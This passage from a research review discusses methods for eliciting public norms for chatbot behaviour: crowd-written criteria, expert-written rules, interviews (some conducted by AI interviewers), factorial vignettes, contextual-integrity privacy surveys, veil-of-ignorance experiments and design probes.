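In OpenAI's 2025 study, participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt and could add their own. The CoVal dataset, which Hitzig and colleagues released in January 2026, contains these criteria for 986 prompts. Each prompt has about 15 criteria on average, after language models filtered out unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory entries.

Participants did not see what others had written, so each new criterion has a rating only from its author. To score a reply, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, add up the results for the criteria the reply meets, and divide by the highest possible total. Before the division, a criterion that 16 people rated 8 on average is worth 16 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 8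 is worth 8 points, half as much.

The researchers also made a core set with at most four criteria per prompt. A language model, with some human review, merged equivalent criteria and picked the highest-rated ones that did not conflict. A reply's core score is the share of these criteria that it meets.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank three further replies to some of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. When people disagree, some gap between these figures is inevitable. If 65% of participants prefer one reply to another, even a perfect score will predict only 65% of individual choices,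 although it will always get the crowd's order right.

The three-quarters figure may be too high. One of the three replies was a favourite from the original study, and the other two were rewrites of it, one of them written to meet more of the criteria. On the original four replies, the full scores matched the crowd's order for 61% of pairs and the core scores for 58%, even though the same people had supplied the ratings. The two sets of replies were too different to compare directly, but developers should not count on the higher figure for new replies.

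Cutting 15 criteria to four made almost no difference to how well the scores predicted rankings, but it changed the norms. One prompt was about whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, would help the US economy. The full set has 13 criteria for this prompt, while the core set has four: the model should cite evidence from real trials, set out the pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusion, avoid implying that poorer people are lazy, and discuss the effect on people's incentive to work.

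The criteria missing from the core set include two that had positive ratings. One was that the reply should stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence" one way or the other. The other seems to be that the reply should reach its own conclusion. The core set leaves the conclusion to the user whatever the evidence shows, which removes the exception for overwhelming evidence.

Averaging the ratings had already hidden some disagreement before the criteria were cut to a core set. A criterion asking for a clear, one-sided stance on basic income has a negative average rating in the full set, but some participants may have wanted such a stance. In another prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants gave positive ratings both to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Neither criterion is in the core set, perhaps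 because the two conflict, so a developer who read only the core criteria would not know that participants had raised the question of tone.

### Goals from the public, rules from experts

A participant who asks a chatbot to cite statistics presumably thinks statistics help people make up their minds. If she is wrong, her rule won't give her what she wants. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, call this mixture of wishes and predictions "normative-empirical conflation". In their example, Alice compares chatbot replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she picks the reply she thinks will make survival more likely. If she lacks medical knowledge, she may pick the more dangerous one. Her mistake would also make agreement harder, because two people who both want the patient to live can support opposite rules if they expect different results.

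Konya and colleagues therefore ask the public only for objectives, which are the outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid and the values it should respect in the process. Experts then write rules they expect to achieve those objectives. The team tried this on three kinds of conversation about mental health, from general questions to emergencies. About 300 Americans discussed the subject online and proposed objectives. GPT-4 condensed the proposals with the broadest support, seven mental-health experts improved the wording, and about 300 members of the public voted on the result. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive demographic group.

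One objective for emergencies was for the user to avoid impulsive actions. A corresponding rule was that the chatbot should avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as "You should just break up with your partner." A member of the public might have thought of the objective but not the rule, or might have supported the opposite rule because they believed blunt advice helps.

Between 96% and 98% of voters supported the sets of objectives. An earlier project, which asked Americans about a complete policy for chatbots on mental health, found 76% support. Konya and colleagues suggest that separating wishes from predictions made the difference. This is plausible, but objectives such as reducing impulsive actions are also very hard to oppose. People are more likely to disagree about the rules, which the public never voted on. The sample was also unusually friendly to AI, since 19% of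 participants were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a national poll.

The experts disagreed about the rules. For each rule and objective, the researchers subtracted the share of experts who thought the rule would hurt from the share who thought it would help. The average was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. A rule would score 0.35 if, for example, half of the experts expected it to help, 15% expected it to hurt and the rest expected no effect.

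The paper's appendix contains some of the best evidence for the argument. Before considering what a rule would do for each objective, the experts said whether they personally supported it. Their support had a weak negative correlation (−0.17) with how useful the rule later was for telling good replies from bad ones. With only 65 replies, this may be noise. But if experts' first reactions to a rule are such a poor guide to whether it works, there is little reason to expect the public's reactions to be a better one.

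The division of labour works best when experts know more than other people about the consequences. It is harder to apply to abortion, because someone may object to a chatbot taking sides even if doing so changes nobody's mind. Konya and colleagues would allow that person to propose neutrality as a value, but somebody would still have to decide what neutrality requires in a particular reply, and no profession has special authority on that.

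### Principles from people's reasons

Participants can also contribute to a list of principles by explaining their choices, without writing any principles themselves. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase this in English. In a longer reply, it says it doesn't recognise "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. An annotator preferred the longer reply. That choice alone might suggest that chatbots should give more detail, but the annotator explained that the shorter reply sounded snarky and dismissive.

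Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses a language model to turn such explanations into general principles. Software groups similar principles, a language model summarises each group, and the principles that best predict annotators' choices go on the list. The method also draws on a separate collection of statements in which people described how AI should behave in general, before talking to any of the models in that study.

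The two sources contain quite different concerns. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the explanations and 11.5% of the general statements; words related to safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%, respectively. People who compare two ordinary replies have little reason to mention safety if both replies are safe. Showing participants examples makes their norms more concrete, as CIP recommends, but it can lead them to omit norms they consider essential and take for granted.

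Bell and colleagues made a list of ten principles, five from each source, and compared it with ten principles inferred from people's choices alone using an existing method. They surveyed 101 people. Of the 51 who saw both lists in full, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. The other 50 rated single principles from the two lists and showed no preference for the new ones. If anything, they rated the older method's principles slightly higher.

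The contents of the lists probably explain this. The older method produced ten versions of the advice to give clear, detailed and relevant answers. Each is sensible on its own, but together they leave out false information, harm and bias, all of which the new list covers. Polis votes don't reveal such gaps either, because people vote on one statement at a time and never on the list as a whole.

The survey does not show that people's reasons made the new list better, because the new list also drew on the general statements, which the older method did not use. When participants explained their preferences, all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list, and the general statements covered those subjects much more fully. A fairer test would give both methods the same statements.

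The researchers also trained a small language model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They coded the replies themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the model trained on the new list, compared with 37% for the other. The two models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

The people whose words went into the new list had no chance to approve it. Bell and colleagues regard such lists as candidates that developers should put to the people affected before using them. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on the original statements but not on the principles the researchers made by merging and rewording them. Konya and colleagues held a final public vote, but only on the objectives.

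## What do interviews bring out that surveys miss?

Interviewers can ask participants what they mean by a norm and when it should apply. If a participant wants a chatbot to stay neutral on abortion, the interviewer can ask whether she would still want this if the user were a frightened teenager, and why. The person who proposed that a chatbot should choose the "least scary" response probably didn't mean this to apply to ghost stories, but the researchers had no chance to ask. Interviews take far longer to conduct and analyse than votes, so most interview studies have been small. Language models can now interview thousands of people, though it isn't clear how well they do it.

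### Questions, follow-ups and codes

Interviews about norms are usually semi-structured. The interviewer asks every participant the same main questions, then follows up freely on the answers. According to *MimiTalk* (2025), which describes an AI interviewing system, this combines the standardisation of a structured interview with the flexibility of an open one.

After the interviews, researchers code the transcripts by attaching a short label to each relevant passage. If a participant says that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two, a coder might label the passage "number of children doesn't matter". The researchers then group related labels into themes, such as "people simplify hard choices".

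Interviewers can influence the result with every follow-up. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes another AI interviewer, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains presuppositions or evaluates the participant's answer. For example, "So you want neutrality because you don't trust tech companies?" supplies a reason that the participant hadn't given. "Good point" is subtler, but it shows participants which answers the interviewer likes. Interviewers also choose which remarks to pursue, and participants are less likely to reconsider their answers if nobody presses them for reasons.

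Coders use their own judgement when they interpret interviews. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) had two people rate how specific interview answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The coders gave the same score to only 53% of answers, but were within a point of each other on 94%. Working out which moral rule a participant is following is surely harder. Two coders who compare their results will catch each other's mistakes, but will miss an assumption they share.

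### Who should get the kidney?

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donor kidney. Participants imagined joining a hospital committee to propose an allocation system. They discussed which facts about patients should count, then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained each choice. Each profile gave the years of life the patient would gain, number of dependents, obesity level, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

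In the first pair, the researchers set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone. The researchers took them from the repeated kidney surveys by Boerstler's team because many respondents had changed their answers to them. These two pairs also divided the interviewees, by 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

Researchers who model such choices often use a linear model, which gives each patient a score:

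score = a × years of life gained + b × number of dependents + c × years waiting + …

Researchers choose the weights a, b and c that best fit the participant's choices. Each extra dependent then adds the same amount to a patient's score, whatever else is true of that patient.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and so considered only whether a patient had any dependents. Suppose someone with this rule chooses a parent of one who would gain 10 years over a childless patient who would gain 15. In a linear model, one dependent must then be worth more than five years of life. She then chooses a parent of one who would gain 15 years over a parent of three who would gain 10, because both have children and the first would gain more years. Now two dependents must be worth less than five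 years. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so one of her choices would count as an error in the fitted model, although she followed a simple rule both times.

A researcher who knew about her rule could replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no variable, but other participants' rules would require different changes. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Two thought dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

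Even where a linear model fits, the same weight can reflect different norms. Participants gave priority to patients who had waited longest because their need was more urgent, because they had suffered longer, or because it was their turn. All of these reasons produce a positive weight on waiting time. But if a new treatment made dialysis painless, suffering would no longer justify this priority, while fairness still would.

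Four participants changed their opinion during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then realised while comparing two patients that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life. A single set of weights would average this person's choices from before and after the change, and might describe a view they never held. Asking participants for reasons may have caused some of these changes, which suits researchers who want considered judgements better than those who want to know what people think when nobody is questioning them.

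Six participants voiced uncertainty. Some wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. Another made a choice but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A model can represent doubt by giving each patient a probability near 50%, but the figure would be the same for someone who is torn, someone who doesn't care and someone who is guessing at a missing fact that a hospital could supply.

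Keswani and colleagues did not fit a linear model to the participants' choices, so these interviews don't show how often one would predict the wrong patient. A model could also predict most choices correctly and still misdescribe the rule behind them. People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable too. When the researchers described five decision strategies, many participants said the closest to their own was weighing features and adding them up, which is roughly the linear model. None of them could give precise weights, and the reasons they had given for particular choices often didn't fit this strategy. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, so an interviewer who wants norms has to ask about the policy separately.

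The interviews produced one clear norm about the AI itself, which choices between patients could not have revealed. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

Keswani and colleagues took about six months to complete 20 interviews. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried a method called Moral Graph Elicitation with 500 Americans. A language model interviews participants, who then judge each other's values.

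The method follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone who picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what she cherishes.

Each participant first picks a hard question that a user might ask a chatbot. The trial had three, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted to know what to do. GPT-4 then asks the participant what a chatbot should consider when answering. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by it themselves, or what someone they admire would pay attention to in such a situation.

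GPT-4 turns the participant's answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One such item from the trial was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. The participant can edit the card until she is satisfied. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with statements like "Abortion is murder".

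GPT-4 then looks for pairs of cards in which the second value might improve on the first, and writes a short story about someone who moves from one to the other. Participants read three of these stories and say whether the person in each became wiser. A person counts as wiser if they no longer need the old value, because the new one makes clear what mattered about it or balances it with something else that matters. Each judgement applies only to a certain context, such as advising someone in distress.

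If most participants who judge a pair agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one. The cards and arrows form the moral graph. To find the leading values in each context, the researchers use PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. In a common version of it, each card divides its score equally among the cards that people judged wiser, and

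a card's score = 0.15 + 0.85 × the total that other cards pass to it

Suppose participants judge tact less wise than honesty, and honesty less wise than honesty with compassion. Tact receives nothing from other cards, so it scores 0.15. Honesty scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.28, and honesty with compassion scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28, or 0.39. The last two have each won one comparison, so a simple count would tie them. PageRank puts honesty with compassion first because it beat honesty, which had itself beaten tact. This assumes participants would also judge it wiser than tact, though perhaps nobody has checked. Klingefjord and colleagues found that such inferences seemed to hold over one step and want more research on longer chains.

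The 500 participants matched the American population on age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and their judgements formed only one small loop. About 89% felt well represented. Participants also saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. The researchers also ran two discussions on Polis with similar samples, and participants rated Moral Graph Elicitation higher than Polis on every question about legitimacy.

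Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted to know whether they could use the graph to find expertise without anyone appointing experts. They found 60 chats in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card from these chats, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. This is suggestive, but it concerns one card that appeared in about 13 of the 60 chats (22%). It also depends on whose experience counts as expertise, since a priest or an adoptive mother might also claim expertise.

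The judgements of wisdom are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 writes each story so that the change looks like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants may be responding to the story more than to the values, a risk the researchers acknowledge. They could test this by giving other participants a story with the change reversed. If those participants also thought the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than public values.

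The drafting may also remove disagreements that participants consider important. Someone who believes that abortion is murder may sincerely approve of a card about finding experienced people to talk to. But the card omits her belief that abortion is wrong, so supporters of abortion rights can easily endorse it. Participants who began with ideological statements were as satisfied with their values as everyone else, which suggests that they didn't feel cheated. Still, a developer who read only the graph would not learn that some participants wanted the chatbot to discourage abortion.

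The cards may also be too general. Participants saw cards from all three of the trial's questions and picked those they thought would be wise to apply to their own question. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for their question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are so general that they apply as readily to a question about abortion as to one about a boy who won't do his homework.

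### Recognising oneself in a model's description

People can approve of a model's account of their values even when a better one is available. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with Day, a friendly AI companion that was given no instructions about values. A model then extracted topics and values from the chats, and participants judged the results in a long interview with a researcher.

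Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that a map of the topics they had discussed reflected their values accurately, and 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. They had also filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. But when they compared two unlabelled charts, one based on their own answers and one on the model's guesses at those answers, 15 preferred the chart based on their own. The model tended to overestimate how much they valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. One participant pointed out that someone who talks mostly about her job will seem to care mostly about it.

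The model also answered questions in each participant's voice, including questions the participants had written themselves. On a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6, its answers to these personal questions averaged 4.83 when based on a month of chats and 4.62 when based on the questionnaire. On a question about the responsibilities of the rich, the answers based on the questionnaire scored slightly higher. The sample was small and came from the researchers' networks, but the month of conversation seems to have added little.

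Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested whether interviews help a language model predict people's choices. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, with ten main questions about different areas of their psychology and a few follow-ups. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and another model tried to predict their answers from the transcripts. It scored 40.0%, compared with 39.2% when it knew nothing about the person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scored 40.7%. Follow-ups tailored to the participant led to no better predictions than fixed ones.

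The transcripts did help the model guess participants' personality types. But for 85% of its mistakes on the dilemmas, another AI model checked the transcripts and found nothing that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. Even when someone describes breaking a rule, an interviewer can't tell from that which rule she would break next. Keswani and colleagues learned more about decisions because they asked people about particular cases and the reasons for their answers. An interviewer who wants to know how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion should therefore ask about that, with examples, rather than about the participant's character.

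### Anthropic Interviewer

Anthropic has built a general research tool around the same idea, called Anthropic Interviewer, which runs on Claude and works in three stages (Anthropic, 2025). In planning, researchers set the study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers edit it. Claude then conducts interviews of 10 to 15 minutes, following the guide but adapting its questions to the answers. In the analysis, Claude and a researcher look for answers to the study's questions and for quotations that illustrate them, while another AI tool groups the transcripts into themes and counts how many people mentioned each one.

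The first 1,250 interviews were mainly a practical test of the tool. Anthropic used crowdwork platforms to recruit 1,000 people from a range of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Claude asked them how they used AI at work and what they expected of it in future, so the study collected experiences and hopes more than norms for a chatbot's behaviour.

Some answers come close to norms. All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A survey that asked only whether artists should stay in control would have found unanimous support and missed how often they gave it up. People's descriptions of their habits can also be wrong. In the interviews, 65% said that AI mainly worked alongside them rather than doing tasks for them,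 while an earlier analysis of real conversations classified only 47% of tasks that way. The samples differed, so self-deception is only one possible explanation.

Percentages from interviews need more careful interpretation than percentages from surveys. Anthropic reports that 69% of the general group mentioned a stigma around using AI at work. The other 31% would have said no in a survey, but in an interview the subject may never have come up, depending on Claude's follow-up questions. The tool's instructions also included the researchers' hypotheses about each group, which could have steered Claude towards evidence for them.

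Among participants, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the experience at 5 or more out of 7. Anthropic says it has since used the tool with almost 81,000 people in 159 countries. It published the transcripts of the first 1,250 interviews, so other researchers can recode them and check for the same themes.

### Do AI interviewers ask good questions?

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer. Both used the same text chat and the same interview guide on asking for help with academic work. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and the AI was a small model running on the researchers' own computers.

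The AI took 3 seconds to write a question, while the human interviewers took 39. It asked an average of 31 questions per interview, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected 65% more text in about the same time. Coders rated answers to the AI and to the humans almost equally relevant. They rated answers to the humans slightly more specific, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for the AI. This difference could easily be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. On the first day, the AI also repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. The researchers discarded those four interviews and revised the system.

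An AI interviewer can ask many questions without asking deep ones. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Chukwuma and colleagues, 2026) classified all 428 turns of a voice interviewer built on a 2025 OpenAI model. Only 4.9% asked for an example or more detail. More than a quarter of the turns with questions contained several at once, although the instructions said to ask one at a time, and participants often answered only the first. The bot also tended to praise answers, which *SparkMe* would count as leading. Better instructions or newer models may well fix much of this. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested five AI interviewers with 450 people. The best one asked specific questions on every planned topic and probed when answers lacked detail. A less successful one kept repeating itself, and one participant complained that it had asked the same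 question six times.

A fixed script limits some of these problems. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) gave their voice interviewer predefined questions about policies such as the minimum wage, partly to keep the AI's own opinions out of the conversation. The interviewer still completed more than 90 interviews of 45 minutes each in two days. However, a scripted interviewer is less able to follow up on unexpected answers.

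Machine coding is fast and consistent, and on some tasks it is about as reliable as human coding. When Ivey and colleagues asked three experts and a language model to judge things like leading and unclear questions, the model agreed with the experts roughly as well as they agreed with each other. Deciding whether someone objects to abortion advice on grounds of fairness or of faith is a different sort of task, so a model may not do it as well. Human coders' mistakes partly cancel out, but a consistent model that misreads religious language may misread it in every transcript, and interviewing more people won't help. If the same model also wrote the guide and asked the questions, it may never have collected the answers that would expose the mistake.

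Participants can correct some of a model's errors about their views. In Fulay's study, they saw the model's prediction of their position and could dispute it. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) describes a survey chatbot that classifies an answer and immediately asks the respondent whether the category is right. A chatbot eliciting norms could read back the rule it had inferred and describe a case where the rule gives an awkward result.

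People's reactions to an AI interviewer are mixed. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* reports a field experiment with 70,000 job applicants, in which people interviewed by an AI voice were 12% more likely to receive an offer. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five of those who could choose picked the AI, though applicants found it less natural. But people discussing chatbots for a small fee lack job applicants' strong reason to give full answers.

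Some of Zhang's participants felt less social pressure with the bot but elaborated less. In Guven's experiment, five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer skipped questions, 22 times in all, while nobody with a human interviewer skipped any. The five may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or grown tired of its questions. Ivey and colleagues found that people who were uncomfortable with a sensitive topic often didn't tell the AI. They tended instead to press a report button, which signalled the AI to change its line of questioning, or to leave a note after the interview, too late to affect the questions.

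## What do invented scenarios and design probes bring out?

Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should respect its users' privacy. People would disagree much more about whether a school's chatbot should alert the nurse when a 15-year-old tells it that she is pregnant. Most could still answer that question within a minute, because friends, teachers and doctors already face similar choices. To judge the privacy principle properly, they would have to imagine all the cases it might cover.

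A scenario fixes things that a principle leaves open, such as who is involved, what they know and what the system can do. Concrete details also make the stakes easier to see. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* first asked people about algorithms that were, for example, 20% more likely to misclassify women than men. Participants may not have grasped what this meant, so a second experiment used absolute numbers and explicit consequences.

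The drawback is that different rules can lead to the same verdict. Someone who thinks the chatbot shouldn't alert the nurse may care about the girl's age, the subject or the fact that nobody asked her. Researchers can find out which by changing these details in the scenario.

### Changing the features of a case

A vignette is a short invented case. In a factorial vignette survey, researchers write a template, vary several of its features and estimate how much each one changes people's ratings.

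Researchers need to vary the features of invented scenarios separately because interesting cases often differ in more than one way. In the trolley problem, people are more willing to divert a runaway trolley onto one person than to push someone in front of it, even though both actions save five others. Pushing involves physical force and uses the victim's death as a means. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* discusses evidence that the effect of each of these features depends on the other.

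Suppose that researchers ask how acceptable it is, from 0 to 100, for a chatbot to tell a user what it thinks about abortion. They vary the user's age and whether she asked for its opinion, and get these average ratings:

| User | Asked for its opinion | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70 | 30 |
| 15-year-old | 40 | 20 |

Comparing only the adult who asked with the girl who didn't would have shown a difference of 50 points, with no way to divide it between age and asking. Comparing all four cases shows that asking adds 40 points for an adult and 20 for a 15-year-old, or 30 on average. Being an adult adds 30 points if the user asked and 10 if she didn't, or 20 on average.

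The averages don't show how the factors interact. A developer who saw only that ratings rise by 30 points on average when the user asks might let the chatbot give its opinion to anyone who asks, even though participants rated this below the midpoint when the user was 15.

When vignettes vary in many features, nobody can rate every combination. Researchers therefore draw each vignette's features at random, so that when they compare ratings on one feature, differences in the others tend to cancel out. The Moral Machine also randomized its scenarios, but its players had to choose between two outcomes, whereas someone who rates vignettes one at a time can reject them all.

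### Contextual integrity

To decide which features of a scenario to vary, many privacy researchers rely on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. It describes each flow by who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the condition on which it passes, called the transmission principle. A patient may gladly give her doctor her medical records in confidence but object if they reach her boss.

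*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) points out that norms don't exist for every possible information flow, so the theory may give no answer on whether a new flow is appropriate. An existing norm can also be illegitimate if it undermines the purposes of its context. A survey finding that most people accept a flow therefore doesn't show that they are right to accept it.

In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) used the five parameters to generate questions about household devices. They combined eight senders, such as a door lock and a fitness tracker, with eight recipients, nine kinds of information and 13 conditions (including no condition), which gave 7,488 possible information flows. They removed those that made little sense, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's heart rate, and asked 1,731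 American adults about the remaining 3,840. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800. People found it much less acceptable for a fitness tracker to send audio recordings than exercise data. They also objected strongly to advertising, indefinite storage, and flows to internet providers or social media accounts.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied the method to ChatGPT conversations. Their template varied seven features, giving about 10,000 possible combinations: the organisation that received the conversations, its location, its purpose, the topic, whether the user had consented or known, whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether identifying details were removed. Each of 300 American ChatGPT users read 30 vignettes and rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

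Only the safeguards had a detectable effect on appropriateness scores. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the score by 4.2 points out of 100, leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.0, and skipping anonymisation lowered it by 1.4. Neither the recipient (a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) made a detectable difference.

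Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedural safeguards than about who gets the data, but the effects are small. A typical vignette scored only about 41 even with all the safeguards, and removing them all lowered the score by less than 8 points. Participants seem to have disliked the sharing with or without the safeguards. Telling users about the collection scored only 0.4 points lower than asking for their consent, so the survey is better evidence of a norm against secrecy than of a norm requiring consent.

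It is odd that the recipient didn't matter, since it did in the household survey and contextual integrity predicts that it should. Perhaps people regard chatbot conversations as private from everybody, or perhaps they skimmed the rest after reading a dozen paragraphs from the same template. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that users may care about distinctions that the vignettes didn't include.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

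Researchers can also ask participants to imagine not knowing a fact about themselves. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. Huang et al. (2020), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked participants who should get scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants opposed favouring the young, but supported it when they imagined not knowing their own age.

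Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, used a veil of ignorance to study which principles people choose for an AI assistant, in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields where trees were plentiful or scarce. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the players who were worst off or help those in the richest fields, which would bring in the most trees overall. Some participants knew which field they had, while others chose before finding out. All of them knew that the fields were unequal and what each principle would do. The other three players were bots, though only participants in the fourth study knew this.

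In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. In the second study, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high, enough to raise a share of 40% to 63%. The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the people who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the others. The veil did not make people more likely to keep the principle of collecting as many trees as possible.

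Participants' attitudes to risk predicted their choices poorly, and whether they mentioned fairness in their explanations predicted them much better. This suggests that they weren't helping the worst-off simply as insurance against getting a bad field, but it isn't conclusive, because they may have thought of the explanations only after choosing. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) adds some support from different experiments, in which people's taste for equality was unrelated to their taste for risk.

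The fifth study replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts of the results. The veil then had no detectable effect on choices, although people behind it still mentioned fairness more often. With 235 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may have contributed to the veil's effect in the other studies by suggesting what the choice was about.

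Related work gives little reason to expect that a veil of ignorance will produce agreement. UniDistance, a Swiss university, describes a laboratory experiment in which stating moral views behind a veil made people less selfish but pushed their judgements of fairness further apart. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that people's preferences behind a veil also differ from those they express as a social planner, who decides for others. Both positions are meant to be impartial, so researchers have to choose between them.

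Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, recalls an older doubt about whether people can set their identities aside at all, and explores whether language models could combine many viewpoints instead. Weidinger's veil of ignorance hid participants' interests from them but not their convictions. The problem is especially serious for abortion, because a participant can imagine not knowing whether she will be rich or poor much more easily than not knowing whether she thinks abortion is wrong.

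### Probes that ask for no verdict

Vignettes and veil experiments both end with a question the researcher has chosen. Design probes, by contrast, are objects or tasks that invite a response without asking for a judgement or a rule. They go back to the "cultural probes" the designers Bill Gaver, Tony Dunne and Elena Pacenti described in 1999. The designers gave older people in Norway, the Netherlands and Italy packages with postcards to answer, maps to mark, a diary and a disposable camera with a list of pictures to take, including something desirable and something boring. They wanted inspiration, and deliberately did not treat the responses as data about a population.

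A probe about chatbots could be a diary in which people note each time a chatbot annoys them during a week. If people discover their norms when something disappoints them, as Schwerzmann and Campolo suggest, the diary would reveal norms that nobody thought to ask about. An imagined future can do the same for systems that don't exist yet. For example, researchers could ask parents to fill in a school complaint form from 2035 about a chatbot that discussed abortion with their daughter. One parent might complain that the chatbot gave an opinion, another that it kept the conversation secret. Neither has to state a rule, so the researcher has to work out what rule, if any, each complaint implies.

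Some probes are more structured. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) used cards based on contextual integrity to explore older adults' concerns about voice-operated devices. The researchers had to debate which category the device belonged to. A vignette template would have fixed that category before any participant saw it.

### Images from South Asia and Montréal

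Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, had participants help create the test prompts. They recruited 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh for two 90-minute group sessions about AI image generators. Between the sessions, participants suggested prompts and named events, landmarks and artists to test. The researchers turned these into 120 prompts and ran each on two of four image generators. Each participant then reviewed images from four or five prompts.

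The suggestions exposed problems that outsiders might have missed. Some participants used the word "Deshi", which refers specifically to Bangladeshis, and got images that looked Indian to them. Images of the Bangladesh Liberation War showed men in turbans, whom one Bangladeshi took for Indian soldiers. A prompt about people spending their day in Peshawar produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws and none of the city's old woodwork or frescoes.

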